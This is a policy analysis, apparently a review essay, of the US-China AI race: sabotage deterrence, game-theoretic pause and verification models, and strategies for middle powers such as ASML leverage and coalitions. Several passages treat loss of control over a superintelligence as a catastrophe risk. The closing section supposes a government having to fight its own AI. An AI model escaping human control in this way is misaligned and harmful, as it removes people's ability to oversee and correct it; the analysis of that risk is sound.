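Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself. If governments see superintelligence as a threat to their survival, they will consider sabotage whether or not there are rules for it, and rules should make it less chaotic. A country with a weak AI sector, such as Russia, might even go to war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

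The argument for MAIM is persuasive if states would attack each other's AI projects anyway, but Mazarr sees little sign that they would. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, adopting MAIM now would create a threat of war that doesn't yet exist. He would prefer that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make themselves harder to cripple in case the promise fails.

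Delaney, who wrote after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply and took it into account, tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work. The estimate depends on three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

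Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will restrain the United States. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China will attack and the United States will not back down. That wouldn't necessarily lead to a world war, but it is a large risk for a one-in-four chance of success. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and the second depends partly on the third, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

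In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways AGI might lead to preventive war and judged the overall probability low. Hendrycks and Khoja sound much more worried, since they consider escalation unavoidable between rational states that don't cooperate. The two views are partly compatible, because covert sabotage is a form of escalation that may never become a war.

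Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of their paper, reached the same conclusion about preventive attacks. A follower that plans to wait might therefore be in the greatest danger after the leader has reached AGI, when the follower's own project is close to success and the leader wants to keep its monopoly.

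### What if both sides sabotage?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to prevent dangerous projects without much actual sabotage. But in Root's model, which treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, the two countries sabotage each other if they play only once. Each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, even though both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated.

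Suppose two countries' economies each grow by 5 if neither sabotages the other and by 2 if both do. If only one does, it grows by 6 and the other by 1. Each country grows by 1 more if it sabotages, whatever the other does, so threats deter neither of them and both grow by 2 instead of 5. In Abecassis's war games, both countries similarly kept sabotaging each other and kept building.

Repeating a game like this often makes cooperation possible. If each side threatens to respond to a single betrayal with permanent sabotage, both should cooperate with these figures as long as they value the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. But Root finds that repetition makes the AI race more competitive and less stable, and that powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes do the same.

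This could happen, for example, if a single betrayal left the victim too far behind to retaliate. The betrayer would then get 6 in every later round too, and caring more about the future would only make betrayal more attractive. For the same reason, deterrence between AI rivals might fail just as a decisive advantage came within reach.

The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that both sides prefer peace to mutual sabotage, but a follower that is rapidly falling behind may not. The leader would then have to offer more than a promise not to attack the follower's data centres to keep it from attacking.

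### If the United States were behind

Most of this debate assumes that China would be the saboteur, but CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also considers what the United States should do if China were ahead. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote it, recommends a scenario exercise to explore when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. If China built AGI first anyway, he wants the United States to be ready to steal or reverse engineer the technology. At an online event, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

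OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that critics widely considered the proposal reckless. This claim comes from an AI-generated summary that doesn't identify the critics. The entry's title also goes further than the study's published recommendation, which was to run an exercise.

Still, the response fits Wildeford and Delaney's point that most people see training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments come to understand the danger. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, a government that attacked first would probably take most of the blame.

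If the United States trailed China in AI, it would still have one of the world's strongest armed forces and a large nuclear arsenal, so it could threaten an attack more credibly than most states that are behind. It might also have less need to carry one out. Stokes argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make China dominant, because China would have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might take a long time or fail. The United States could use the delay to steal or copy the system. Like sabotage, theft might provoke retaliation, but it would give the United States a working model instead of only depriving China of one.

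### Who should confront early?

Early confrontation beats waiting only if several conditions hold at once. The follower must expect the leader to gain an advantage that nuclear weapons and other defences can't offset. It must also be able to see that advantage coming, do lasting damage, and survive the leader's response. And it must have little hope of catching up by other means, since a state whose prospects are improving would sacrifice them by confronting the leader.

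China doesn't currently meet these conditions. It has a nuclear deterrent, it is only months behind, and it relies on American-designed chips for much of its computing power. Sabotage would endanger the benefits it gets from waiting. Its calculation could change if the United States cut off those chips and American AI began to improve itself so fast that copying no longer helped.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leader's projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. But Russia also has a very large nuclear arsenal, so if Fearon is right about deterrence, it could lose the AI race badly and still be safe from conquest. It would gain more by making sure its weapons could survive a first strike than by attacking a data centre.

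A state without nuclear weapons would nearly always be making a mistake if it attacked a superpower's AI projects alone. It might do a little damage in secret, but if the superpower found out, it could punish the attacker severely and then carry on with the project. A group of middle powers might have more influence.

A nuclear-armed follower also has an option between waiting and attacking. It can prepare to disrupt the leader's projects, tell the leader privately which developments would alarm it most, and keep trying to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare for such attacks. Preparing would have few downsides for the follower unless the leader discovered the preparations and mistook them for the start of an attack.

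## Would a follower do better by racing, pausing or agreeing?

A follower that leaves the leader's data centres alone still has to decide how fast to build its own AI. It can race, pause, or agree with the leader that both will slow down. In recent formal models of this choice, a follower rarely gains by pausing while the leader races. It can gain a lot from a mutual pause, but only if each side would detect cheating by the other in time.

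### Racing against a leader that has paused

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each decide once, at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A pause is temporary, so a state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first. Racing is faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A safe victory is worth 1. Coming second to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

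Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. The winner takes everything (W = 1), and losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good (C = 2). With the other values from Roussel and colleagues' main example, the average payoffs are:

| Choices | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0% |
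| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.57 | 0.18 | 5% |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.54 | −0.27 | 14.6% |
| Both race | 0.47 | −0.22 | 15% |

Whatever the other side does, the leader does better by pausing and the follower does better by racing. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. For the follower, racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent, which is worth the added danger. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. The follower would join the pause only if C were above about 3.7, and the leader would race too if C were below about 1.

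But if the rivals are evenly matched and C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. This shows that many people are worried, but not that any government thinks losing control would be almost four times as bad as winning would be good.

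*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a greater danger of catastrophe doesn't deter a race. Suppose the first state to deploy AGI gains 10 and the other gains 2, but deployment has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each would lose 100. On average, being first is worth −10 and being second −18. This difference of 8 stays the same however bad the disaster would be, so both states race even though the result is worse for them than having no AGI.

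The danger makes no difference in that model because each state faces the same disaster whichever of them deploys. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a cautious winner avoids the disaster, so a state with a good chance of winning can make everyone safer by pausing. A distant follower doesn't have that chance, and in the example, its pausing against a racing leader reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 14.6 per cent. So while the leader is racing, the two models lead to much the same advice for such a follower.

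*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries may still race when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, but that cooperation then becomes more stable. The model's two countries are identical, so it can't show how being behind changes the choice.

### Is it dangerous for a follower to catch up?

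Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are less worried about a racing follower in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

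Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year, that a rival's racing lowers them by 10 per cent a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. The outcome then depends on the yearly risk of disaster while the leading firm is ahead of safety research:

- Below 5 per cent, the firms can't sustain a slowdown, and both race.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may both race or both keep to the pace of safety research. Either outcome is stable.
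- Above 10 per cent, a permanent race is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

When the firms do slow down, the leader slows first. It waits while the follower races to draw level, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. If the follower held back too, the leader would have less reason to wait. The leader won't wait if safety research is too far behind.

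The follower can race safely in this model because the risk depends only on the most capable system. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that a racing follower might win with an unsafe system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each country's AI can cause a catastrophe, even if the other country's is more capable. In its illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader caps its own monthly risk while the follower keeps racing, the chance rises to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader just as AI is becoming most dangerous, which lets the follower's less safe programme draw level.

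The better assumption depends on how the follower catches up. A follower adds little danger if it reproduces a system the leader already runs safely and takes the same precautions, but it could add a great deal if it skips those precautions to save time.

### Slowing down without seeing the rival

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that start level and advance at the same speed. Either can stop, but it cannot restart. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm could immediately see the other stop, neither would go beyond the point where the extra profit no longer justified the risk. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops becomes a permanent follower while its rival continues and may cause a disaster.

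In one of their examples, a race would take a year on average to cause a disaster, if the unit of time is a year. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, and racing for ever is worth 1.2. Stopping alone is worth only 0.7 if the rival never stops. Suppose each firm thinks there is just an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the sort that would ever stop:

- If news of a stop takes three years to arrive on average, the firms may still both stop at once, though they may also race to disaster.
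- If it takes one year, they race. Each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops.
- If it takes four months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a reasonable rival would soon find out and stop too.

So as news gets faster, cooperation can first break down and then recover. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster news never makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to that model by assuming that a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm releases a product. Until then, the firm can race in secret and build a lead that the rival never closes.

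With the profit figures above and a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, a slowdown is possible at a 6 per cent yearly risk of disaster only if firms can hide their progress for no more than about 17 months. At a 7.5 per cent risk, the limit is just over four years. Above 10 per cent, the danger is enough to sustain a slowdown however long firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this period by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research.

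The two models differ because firms can restart in one but not the other. A firm that can restart loses little by slowing down, and early warning lets it respond sooner to cheating. A firm that must stop for good has more reason to wait for proof, and it loses less by waiting when news arrives faster. A follower should therefore be more willing to accept a pause that lets it keep its chips and researchers than one that requires it to dismantle its data centres.

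### How long could a pause last?

In Gan's model, both countries agree to stop improving their AI while continuing their safety research. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less left to learn from them as the gap closes.

If the follower cheats, the leader keeps its lead only if

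detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

Here the implementation delay is the time the leader needs to restart its own development. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country's AI has improved. A leader that needed ten months to discover cheating would be safe at the start of the agreement but not a year later.

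Each country values cooperation at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. A country that cheats but is found out in time gets only 1.0, because its rival restarts and the race resumes. Twelve months into the pause, with no implementation delay, Gan's calculation goes like this:

1. The leader has 8.61 months to discover cheating by the follower.
2. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of discovery in that time is at least 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
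3. To achieve this, monitoring must uncover cheating at a rate of 0.0445 discoveries a month.
4. Each country pays 27 × 0.0445 = 1.2 for that monitoring, which leaves it with 1.3. Since a race is worth only 1.0, both countries stay in the agreement.

After 24 months, the same deterrent costs each country 1.8 and leaves it with 0.7, so both would rather race. The agreement stops being worthwhile at 18.9 months. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response make it last longer:

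| Implementation delay | Monitoring at half the cost | Monitoring at Gan's main cost | Monitoring at double the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 months | 18.9 months | Never worthwhile |
| 1 month | 30.6 months | 14.8 months | Never worthwhile |
| 2 months | 25.4 months | 10.9 months | Never worthwhile |

If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and can verify it, the 18.9 months increase to 25.5. That is still much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China.

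In Gan's example, monitoring deters cheating even though a country that cheated would escape detection 68 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than the agreement is worth. The example assumes a government that weighs its chances as coolly as Gan does.

An agreement becomes harder to sustain as the follower gets closer. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could overtake a paused leader in 4.4 months. At the monitoring cost Gan mainly uses, no agreement would then be possible. A follower that expects little from a race also gains less by cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat. If the leader could expect 60 per cent of the control at stake instead of half, the agreement would last only 2.9 months. Gan's results therefore suggest that an agreement is more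 likely to last with a follower that is well behind in computing power but has enough influence to expect a large share of control.

The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. With the much higher risks in his own scenario, the threat to restart isn't believable during the first six months because doing so would be too dangerous, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. His more general point, that an agreement can weaken while the visible gap stays the same, depends much less on the numbers.

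Gan calculates how long the leader has to respond to cheating but mostly assumes that the follower has 12 months. If growing computing power similarly shortens the follower's time, the agreement might last 12.4 months instead of 18.9. He also leaves out of his monitoring costs the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which worried Saddam Hussein and would worry most weaker states.

The follower may not want to pause if the leader will do so alone. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29 per cent. The follower therefore gets nearly all the safety of a joint pause without giving up any progress. It gains more from joining if this persuades the leader to pause for longer, since a 24-month pause by both would reduce the chance to 7 per cent.

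### Can the leader make a believable promise?

Even if inspections work, a pause will eventually end, and the leader may then extend its lead. The follower needs reason to believe that the leader won't use a decisive advantage against it. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines this commitment problem through four kinds of costly signal.

Suppose the follower doesn't know whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. If the follower isn't reassured, it will start a preventive war in which either type of leader would lose 50. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage. A restrained leader has no use for that advantage, but an aggressive one would gain 100 by dominating the follower.

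| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Restrains it if breaking the pledge costs more than 100 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A large one-off gift to an international body | None |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Yearly contributions to that body | None |
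| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | A deposit held by a third party | Restrains it if the deposit is worth more than 100 |

Sunk and installment costs fail to show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader has more reason to accept them. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 50 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 150, since it also wants the chance to dominate later. A follower that took a large gift as proof of good intentions could easily be fooled.

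The leading country could in principle tie its hands by making a promise that others would punish it for breaking. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country benefited, and other governments might no longer be able to. The leading country could instead hand over a deposit that it would lose if it broke the promise. A deposit doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, but it would have to be enormous, and the leading country would have to be unable to seize it back. Rapid economic growth could also make a vast sum seem trivial later. And even a sincere president's aims might change after a few years of overwhelming power.

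A stronger promise would make domination impossible instead of just discouraging it. The leader could build AI that lacks the most threatening capabilities, or that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers can't yet make their models refuse reliably, and the follower would have to check that the leader had no secret systems. Each AI that helped build its successor would also have to pass on the restriction. If nobody could remove the restriction, a badly designed system might be impossible to correct.

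*Demonstrating Restraint* recommends combining several imperfect measures, including regular diplomacy and a commitment to sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The measures don't have to be permanent if the follower expects to catch up or find another way to protect itself. They might be enough for a follower with a secure nuclear arsenal, but probably not for one without.

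### Can a follower reassure the leader?

The leader may distrust the follower too, because a rising state has reason to behave well while it is weak and reveal its aims later. According to Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline*, this incentive is the basis of the conventional view that a rising state's cooperation is poor evidence of its intentions.

Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, argues that the stronger side can learn more from a rising state's cooperation if it practices limited containment, short of war. Containment reduces what a hostile state can gain by pretending to be friendly. Suppose such a state would gain 30 by pursuing its aims openly now and 50 by pretending to cooperate and pursuing them later. It would then pretend. If containment reduces the later gain to 20, it does better to act openly, so a state that still cooperates is more likely to be sincere.

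If the United States kept some export controls on AI chips however China behaved, China might gain less by feigning cooperation, and American officials might have more reason to believe in any cooperation they saw. A Chinese government with limited aims might be better off with these controls than with a promise of unrestricted trade that Washington was too suspicious to keep. But this argument supports only limited controls, because even a government with no hostile aims would have reason to resist controls severe enough to threaten China's economy or security.

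Schram and Yoder argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that the ability to fight limited conflicts can help potential adversaries build trust. A follower that remains exposed to modest punishment may be easier to trust than one that has made sure it cannot be punished. But the same exposure also makes a weaker side easier to bully.

### Making it safer to come second

A state that can't rely on its rival's promises can reduce what it would lose by coming second. Frelinger and Mueller propose a resilience strategy for the United States, called AGI Rideout, which draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It combines a sturdier AI industry with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve.

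A follower wouldn't need anyone's agreement to disperse its computing, protect its power grid and communications, and invest in defences against cyberattacks and drones. Unlike a pause, these measures don't require it to know what the leader is doing.

Resilience could also make a pause more attractive. In the example from Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower joins the leader's pause only if C is above about 3.7. If better defences raised the value of coming second from nothing to 0.3, that threshold would fall to about 2.3, because the follower would have less need to gamble on an unsafe victory. But resilience might do little to protect the follower if the leader lost control of a superintelligence, so the follower would still have an interest in how carefully the leader proceeded.

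### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

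The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements that followed the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

None of these reported commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or lets it inspect the other's data centres. *Demonstrating Restraint* would class most of them as cheap talk, meaning statements that an aggressive government could make as easily as a restrained one. They may still be useful, because governments need regular contact to negotiate anything stronger, and an incident channel could help them tell an accident from an attack. But China would be unwise to slow its AI programme because of them. It would have a better reason to do so if both countries declared how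 many advanced chips they have and let inspectors count them.

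## What can states without frontier AI do?

Most countries have no part in the talks between the United States and China, although they depend on one or both for advanced AI. In 2026 Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, then its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. Washington later lifted the order, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) points out that much of the world can use frontier AI only as long as Washington allows it.

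### Why delay costs leverage

Waiting can work for China if it expects to catch up, but most middle powers expect to fall further behind. The United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, while all other countries combined released 13. A middle power still has things a superpower wants, such as chip factories, customers and military bases, but these lose their bargaining value once the superpower can do without them.

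Suppose a superpower would need five years to replace a component that only one country makes. Cutting off the supply today would set the superpower back five years. If it has already begun building its own factories, a cutoff next year would set it back only four years, and a cutoff after five years wouldn't set it back at all. The supplier should therefore bargain early, but pushing too hard would give the superpower a reason to build faster.

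Governments can still sensibly put off some decisions, including which side to choose. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap ones. If cheap models remain good enough for most purposes, a country loses little by choosing its supplier later. If progress is fast and the gap is wide, the United States will have the means and motive to ration its best models. A strong position in the supply chain would give a country bargaining power in almost any of these futures, but it takes years to build, so governments shouldn't wait to start. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how many of them AI would need.

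### Can middle powers stop a superpower?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that without an international agreement to prevent dangerous AI, automated AI research will widen the leader's lead. The race would end in one superpower's permanent dominance, an attack by a superpower that is about to lose, or a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Middle powers lack the resources to compete and have no reliable way to stop the race alone.

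The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could each withhold something that superpowers need for their AI chips. According to the paper, this would likely delay an AI programme but not stop it, because the superpowers would probably build domestic supply chains within a handful of years. An embargo also wouldn't switch off the chips already in American data centres, so it would do little against a project only months from completion.

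A delay could still matter a great deal if it affected only one superpower. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so setting the United States back by a year could put China ahead. Forethought wants middle powers to use this rivalry by helping the United States beat China in exchange for access to the best AI, and by being ready to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead if Washington refuses. It admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. Taiwan could hardly strengthen the country that threatens to invade it, and Japan or the Netherlands would risk losing American military protection.

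Some middle powers, such as Britain and France, have nuclear weapons, but they would struggle to deter AI development with them. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, any nuclear red line would be both "hazy and terminal". It would be hazy because AI research has no equivalent of an army crossing a border, which everyone would recognise as a violation. It would be terminal because a government can't enforce it in steps, as it can with sanctions or with sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A French president would have to threaten a war that would destroy France in response to a training run that French spies might have misunderstood. Nuclear threats are much more believable as protection against invasion.

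### The Dutch machines that print chips

The Netherlands has one of the best bargaining positions of any middle power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips. Negele, Juijn and colleagues explain in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) that manufacturers use these machines for every advanced AI chip, with the partial exception of one of Huawei's. The machines are very hard to copy. Their laser system has 457,329 parts, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon invested heavily in rival machines without success.

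The clearest use of this power so far served American aims. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government blocked exports of EUV machines to China and later restricted exports of some older machines. These controls significantly slowed China's progress in advanced chips.

Negele and colleagues also consider whether Europe, in a dispute with the United States, could delay new ASML machines for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, or refuse to maintain the ones it already has. They present this as an extreme scenario and don't recommend it. ASML relies on American technology, notably for its lasers, and American export rules cover many foreign products made with such technology. Europe also depends on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy, so each side could badly hurt the other. The EU would also find it hard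 to act quickly, because national governments mostly control their own exports.

Putting more pressure on China could lead it to retaliate economically, and would give it even more reason to develop its own chipmaking machines. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, already produces fairly advanced chips by using older machines to print each pattern in several steps.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls using this kind of leverage "economically suicidal" but thinks desperate governments might try it anyway. Suppose the Netherlands withheld ASML's chipmaking machines to regain AI access worth 10 units, and American retaliation would do 50 units of damage. Washington would know the Dutch had more to lose than to gain, so it wouldn't believe the threat. If access became worth 100, the threat would be believable, but by then the United States might no longer need Dutch machines.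 ASML probably protects the Netherlands best by giving Washington a reason to stay on good terms with it, without the Dutch making threats.

### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that can't stop the race can join one side, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the Vassal's Wager. The middle power bets that its patron will win the race safely and then respect its sovereignty, and it has no recourse if the patron breaks its promises.

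Allying with a superpower may improve a country's prospects less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 64 per cent chance that one superpower wins without a ruinous war or a loss of control, and that the country's patron is the winner in 60 per cent of those cases. Suppose also that the winner respects the sovereignty of its own allies 70 per cent of the time, of neutral countries 50 per cent, and of its rival's allies 30 per cent. The ally then has about a 35 per cent chance of keeping its sovereignty, compared with 32 per cent for a neutral country. Choosing a side adds only about three percentage points because it doesn't reduce the 36 per cent chance of ruinous war or loss of control, and it makes a victory by the other superpower more dangerous.

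Aligning with a stronger power can also fail long before anyone builds superintelligence. At the start of June 2026, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* warned that such alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The American order cutting off allied users came the same month. ECFR adds that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain.

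For a country in immediate danger from a neighbour, aligning with a leading AI power may still be the best choice for the next few years, since it brings advanced technology quickly. Chatham House advises such countries to put the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them, and to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems and switch suppliers.

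### A coalition against superintelligence

The researchers who described the Vassal's Wager have since proposed that middle powers instead form a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The coalition would press other countries to accept inspections and limits like those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Unlike that agreement, which relies on the United States and China to lead it, the coalition plan doesn't depend on either country cooperating at first.

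Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition, and imports of AI services from them. If a country's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would set the red lines and the response to each in advance, so that members acted together and the target found it harder to single out one member for retaliation.

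The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. The EU has about 17 per cent of the GDP but about 5 per cent of the people. India has nearly 4 per cent of the GDP and about 18 per cent of the people, so together they would just pass both thresholds. As more countries joined, others would lose more by staying out. The researchers hope that a superpower would eventually join too, since it could then help isolate its rival.

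Leicht considers the plan honest about what stopping a superpower would take, but politically impossible. It gives members no safe way to back out, and each could gain a great deal by deserting. Suppose each of ten members raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, success is worth 20 to each of them, and American retaliation takes 3 from each. If all ten stay, each can expect to gain 10 and lose 3. But a member that leaves gives up only 1, which is 5 per cent of 20, and avoids losing 3. To prevent this, the coalition would have to impose a penalty of more than 2 on deserters, and a larger one if Washington offered them special access to its AI.

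No penalty would be necessary if members valued success at more than 60. A government might value it that highly if it believed that superintelligence would probably end its independence or kill its citizens. The plan therefore depends on governments sharing that belief early enough. A superpower that thought it was two years from permanent dominance might put up with any embargo, and the coalition would then have to choose between giving up and using force.

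Middle powers have found it hard to stay united over much smaller sacrifices. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* reports that in September 2026 the EU agreed to lift sanctions on two Russian oligarchs, after France asked for one exemption and Luxembourg then demanded another. But middle powers don't always give in to pressure. Canada imposed a matching tariff after trade talks collapsed in August and the United States put a 50 per cent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods.

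By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, had called for measures to control frontier AI. Britain did not sign their statement, which Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes as just a call to action.

### Pooling, hedging and staying ambiguous

Cooperation is easier when it doesn't directly challenge a superpower. ECFR wants the EU to start a club of middle powers that would share the costs of developing frontier AI. Chatham House compares such proposals to Airbus, which European countries created together to compete with the dominant aircraft makers. But it doesn't expect countries that pool their resources to match the superpowers' scale. EU countries rely overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models. If Washington cut off access, a shared model could keep hospitals and ministries running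 even if it was a year behind the frontier.

Countries can also set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Negele and colleagues think the EU could ask for guaranteed access in return for its market, because American companies will need foreign customers to pay for ever larger training runs. Leicht expects the companies to ask Washington for help whenever European rules become a real burden.

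A country can hedge by buying from several suppliers and building its own systems where independence matters most. Japan, for example, uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services but invests in Japanese-language models for its government. Open models make this cheaper, but Chatham House warns that combining systems takes a lot of expertise, and that buying from America, China and Europe may make all three suspicious.

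South Korea has put off choosing between the superpowers. Tran (2026) notes in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, although it is a close American ally. When the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to decide where to invest. South Korea's ambiguity gives each superpower a reason to treat it well, for fear of pushing it towards the other. Unlike a secret build-up, it hides no weapons, since both superpowers know what South Korea makes.

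But the waivers depended on American goodwill, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran also doesn't claim that South Korea followed a deliberate plan. The case therefore suggests that delay can give a country more time, but it is weaker evidence that delay gives lasting influence.

### Using AI better than its makers do

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. How much a country gains from this may depend on how many developers compete for its business. Suppose AI adds 100 to its output. Several competing developers might charge 20 and leave the country with 80, while a developer with the only good enough model might charge 80 and leave it with 20.

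Forethought is fairly hopeful about the prospects of states without frontier AI. AI needs factories, workers and local knowledge to create wealth, and most of these are outside the United States. Heavy use of AI abroad also gives AI companies more to lose if their government cuts off foreign customers. But a country that has rebuilt its economy around foreign AI would lose even more from a cutoff. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, middle powers would lose much of their diplomatic leverage if superpowers' companies automated large parts of the middle powers' economies, even if AI never became powerful enough to decide a war.

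### A say in how superintelligence behaves

If middle powers can't keep up economically, Forethought's second plan is for them to demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become enormously rich, and its allies would have less reason to fear its success.

The restriction would bind the Americans only if they could never remove it, and accepting that would in effect hand political and military power to an AI. Inspectors couldn't verify that the restriction was permanent by examining the software alone. They would also have to judge who would win if the American government fought its own AI, which Forethought compares to predicting the outcome of a civil war.

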